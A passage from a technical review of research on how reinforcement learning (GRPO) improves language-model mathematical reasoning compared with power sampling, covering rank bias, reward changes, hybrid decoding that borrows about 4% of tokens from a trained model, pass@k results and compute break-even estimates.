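To find out why, they ranked each training theorem's correct proofs by probability under the initial model, then checked which ones GRPO had made more probable. It had usually raised the probability of proofs that were already likely and almost never that of the least likely ones, a pattern they call rank bias.

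Making rare proofs more likely helps most when the model gets many attempts. Suppose training multiplies the chance of proving a theorem in one attempt by 1.2. If that chance was 1/2, pass@1 gains 10 points and pass@512 gains almost nothing. If it was 1/512, pass@1 gains only 0.04 points, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

He and colleagues suspect that GRPO's bias towards likely solutions comes from the way the optimiser updates the weights, as GRPO's formula does not favour them. They countered the bias by reducing the reward for probable proofs. A correct proof earned 0.75 if it was the most probable of the 32 attempts at a theorem, and 0.99 if it was the least probable. Wrong proofs still earned nothing. They also strengthened the penalty for moving away from the initial model and made two passes of updates over each batch.

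With these changes, GRPO solved 8,065 of 9,600 training theorems in one pass, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO and 7,707 for the untrained model. In a larger run, pass@128 on 200 held-out theorems rose from 83.1% to 88.8%. A common training recipe therefore tends to favour likely solutions, and changing the reward can reduce this tendency.

### Evidence that rewards add something

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also changes the training objective, and reports higher pass@k than the base model in most settings, even at very large k. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved three problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained model solved. Under the base model, its correct responses had much higher perplexity than the base model's own wrong responses. This comparison slightly overstates how unusual the correct responses were, because text a model wrote nearly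 always has low perplexity under that model. Three problems is also a small sample, and no finite number of failures proves that the base model could never solve them.

Mittal and colleagues made the cleanest comparison between rewarding likelihood and rewarding correctness, using the same training procedure for both. At its best checkpoint, likelihood training brought Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 63.5% on MATH500, compared with 66.8% for correctness training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's best scores were 45.5% with likelihood training and 51.5% with correctness training. On the harder AIME and HMMT problems, correctness training beat every form of sharpening they tried. It was also stable, whereas likelihood training collapsed.

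Other work from 2025 claims that longer training can expand what a model can solve, or that models learn new skills by combining old ones. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, calls the debate fundamental and unresolved.

### Power sampling beside a trained model

In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested how much of reinforcement learning's gain can be recovered by power sampling. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They also ran Karan and Du's Markov chain sampler on the same models without GRPO training, using α = 4 and ten proposals per block. Every method had a limit of 8,192 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

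| Test | Model | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
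| | Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH-500, power sampling scored 2.35 to 3.50 points higher than sampling at temperature 0.6, but 9.6 to 10.9 points lower than the trained models. It recovered 17.7% of the gain from training for Qwen3-4B, 19.2% for Qwen3-8B and 26.7% for Llama.

Even that improvement came mostly from greater reliability. Over eight attempts with Qwen3-4B, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once (a pass@8 of 80.0%), while ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 solved 408 (81.6%). Power sampling solved only two problems that ordinary sampling missed, while ordinary sampling solved ten that power sampling missed.

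On AIME, power sampling beat greedy decoding by 0.4 points in one of four cases and trailed it by 2.9 to 7.1 points in the other three. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% under ordinary sampling to 22.4% under power sampling, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. A variant that ran the chain only where the two models probably disagreed scored 9.84% over 120 AIME problems, against 10.00% for ordinary sampling.

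### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

The same researchers then asked which of the trained model's choices account for its gain. A program gives the base and trained Qwen3-4B models the same text and compares their most probable next tokens. If these differ, the program writes the trained model's choice; otherwise, it samples from the base model at temperature 0.6. The trained model thus supplies about 4% of the tokens.

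On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the base model scored 10.00%, this hybrid 18.44%, and the trained model 19.32%. The hybrid therefore recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, it recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain across the three pairs of models.

The hybrid's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so four per cent is about 250 borrowed tokens per response, described in the paper's title as "a few decisions". In a sample of successful responses, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and the experiment does not show how many of them mattered. Each replacement also changes the text that the base model continues from, and the base model's own responses averaged only 3,248 tokens.

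Some replacements clearly did matter. One AIME problem is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives families of 67 and 51 pairs. In one hybrid response, the text had reached a total of 118, and the base model's most probable next token would have started a new section, but it was replaced with the trained model's choice, "Wait". The base model then checked for overlap, found that both families contain (0, 0), and reached the correct answer, 117. Unaided, it failed all 16 attempts at this problem.

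The most regular replacement was the first word. The trained model almost always opens with "Alright", while the base model usually preferred "To" or "Assistant", the latter a continuation of the chat format. Forcing "Alright" and leaving everything else to the base model recovered 35% of the gain. Further experiments separated the opening from the later choices:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
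| Base model | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 |
| The same, with the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.74 | 36.67 |
| Trained model's top token at disagreements | 18.44 | 43.33 |
| Trained model | 19.32 | 40.00 |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48 | 20.83 |

After the same opening, the trained model's later choices added 5.2 points, more than half of the total gain. Using the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed added only 1.5 points. The improvement therefore depends largely on choosing tokens that the base model does not rank first, and lowering the temperature makes those tokens rarer.

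Power sampling could in principle choose them, because the lookahead factor can promote a less likely token whose continuations are more concentrated. The AIME scores show that the sampler did not do this often enough to help. They don't show whether exact samples from the power distribution would help, since the sampler may have approximated that distribution poorly.

Just copying the trained model's habits does not produce the benefit either. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, but using rules to insert the word at fixed kinds of places more than halved accuracy. In another test, all 282 responses that received at least six insertions were wrong.

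A classifier using only the base model's token probabilities and the position in the text identified the places where the two models' distributions differed most. Given one such place and one ordinary place, it ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. This fits the idea behind cutting a Markov chain at uncertain points, but finding those points doesn't determine which continuation is right.

### What 256 attempts show

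At 256 attempts, the advantage of training disappeared for both Qwen3 models, much as Yue and colleagues had found with earlier ones. The hybrid kept its advantage:

| | Qwen3-4B, pass@1 | Qwen3-4B, pass@128 | Qwen3-4B, pass@256 | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 | 19.8 | 68.3 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 57.1 | 61.4 | 28.3 | 66.8 |
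| Hybrid | 19.0 | 61.0 | 67.5 | 27.2 | 72.5 |

For Qwen3-4B, the hybrid beat the trained model by 6.1 points at 256 attempts (confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). The interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero. Mixing whole responses from the trained and base models, with 92% from the trained one, gave the same pass@1 as the hybrid but only 61.45% at 256 attempts, so the benefit seems to come from combining the models within a response. Across 16 responses to a problem, the hybrid produced an average of 9.7 distinct openings, compared with 3.2 for the trained model and 15.6 for the base model.

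These results fit the weak version of the hypothesis, since the base model solved as many problems as the trained one when it had 256 attempts, but they fit the strong version badly because a sampler that favours likely text recovered little of the gain. They also show that judging a trained model by its poor coverage underestimates the value of its choices. The hybrid cannot replace training because it runs the trained model at every step.

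### Why the 2025 result looked better

Karan and Du's scores give much higher recovery rates by the same formula. On MATH500, power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from training for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 86% for Qwen2.5-7B. Several differences between the experiments could explain the higher rates, and researchers have tested only some of them.

Different baselines explain only part of the difference in recovery rates. Karan and Du measured gains from plain sampling, while *What RL Brings to Reasoning* used a baseline at temperature 0.6, which already captures much of the easy improvement. Karan and Du's recovery rates fall to 61% and 70% when measured from their own low-temperature scores, but these are still far above the 18% to 27% reported in October 2026.

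The rest comes from both a larger gain from training and a smaller gain from the sampler. Training added 9.5 and 11.2 points over low-temperature sampling in 2025, and about 13 points over a warmer baseline, at temperature 0.6, in 2026. Power sampling added 5.8 and 7.8 points in 2025, and at most 3.5 in 2026. Stronger training may explain the larger training gain, although the warmer baseline could also have left more room for improvement. The sampler's smaller gain matters at least as much. Nobody has compared the sampler with the newer training recipe on the original models, which would separate the two effects.

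Problem difficulty is the best-tested explanation. The same Qwen3 models, with the same sampler settings, improved on MATH-500 but not consistently on AIME. Mittal and colleagues found a similar pattern with other models, including worse results than plain sampling on AIME and HMMT. But neither study separates the effect of difficulty from that of solution length, and AIME solutions tend to be long.

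The 2026 experiment divided its 8,192-token limit into 16 blocks of 512 tokens, whereas Karan and Du used blocks of 192. Both used ten proposals per block, so a 679-token answer gets 20 proposals with the larger blocks instead of 40, and each block adds more text at once. Using the smaller blocks for a full-length response would require generating about 2.6 times as many tokens. The AIME result applies to only one configuration of one sampler, because the researchers did not vary the block size, the number of proposals or the exponent. Better settings might recover more of the gain.

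The low recovery may depend on the choice of models, which has been partly tested. Three pairs from two families gave similar results on MATH-500, so it isn't specific to one model, but none of the three was in the 2025 paper. Phi-3.5-mini was in that paper, but it provides little evidence about parity because its GRPO training had failed.

### Equal scores and equal behaviour

Two methods can each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly but have only 50 correct answers in common. A matching score therefore does not show that training works by sharpening, though it does show that sampling can replace training for someone who needs that score on that test.

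Karan and Du found some evidence that power sampling and GRPO behave similarly, since both produced responses in which the base model was unusually confident. But they also found that the two methods differed in response variety and pass@k, so the methods were not doing quite the same thing even where their scores were close.

The Qwen3-4B results on MATH-500 show a larger difference. Within 16 attempts at temperature 0.6, the trained model solved 94.7% of the problems and the base model 82.9%. Training therefore made many more problems solvable in a modest number of attempts, while power sampling mainly raised the success rate on problems that ordinary sampling already solved. Some of the trained model's advantage may come from learning to finish with an answer the grader could read. The share of responses without such an answer fell from 40.8% to 2.7% during training.

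### Paying once or paying for every question

Where the two methods do reach similar accuracy, the choice depends on how many questions there are. Training becomes cheaper after

questions = (tokens generated in training) / (tokens per sampled answer − tokens per trained answer).

The Qwen3-4B training run took 460 steps. Each step used 128 problems with eight responses per problem, so the run generated about 471,000 responses. The median response late in training was 3,917 tokens long, which would put the total at about 1.8 billion tokens. This estimate is probably too high, because early responses were much shorter.

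With blocks of 512 tokens, the sampler generates about 75,000 tokens to produce a 3,248-token answer, while the trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens. The sampler therefore generates about 68,000 more tokens per question, and after roughly 27,000 questions this extra exceeds the number of tokens generated in training. That comparison leaves out weight updates, which added about 60% to the time spent generating and checking responses in He and colleagues' runs. Including them would raise the threshold to around 43,000 questions.

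When the training run is smaller, training can use less total compute than sampling after fewer queries. He et al. trained their prover on four graphics processors in at most 36 hours, or 144 processor-hours. Training also requires questions with checkable answers and, as the failed Phi run shows, someone to choose stable settings. Without such questions, sampling may be the only practical choice.

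The break-even calculation assumes that sampling and the trained model give equally good answers. On AIME, sampling was less accurate, and it would have used about eleven times as many tokens per question as the trained model.
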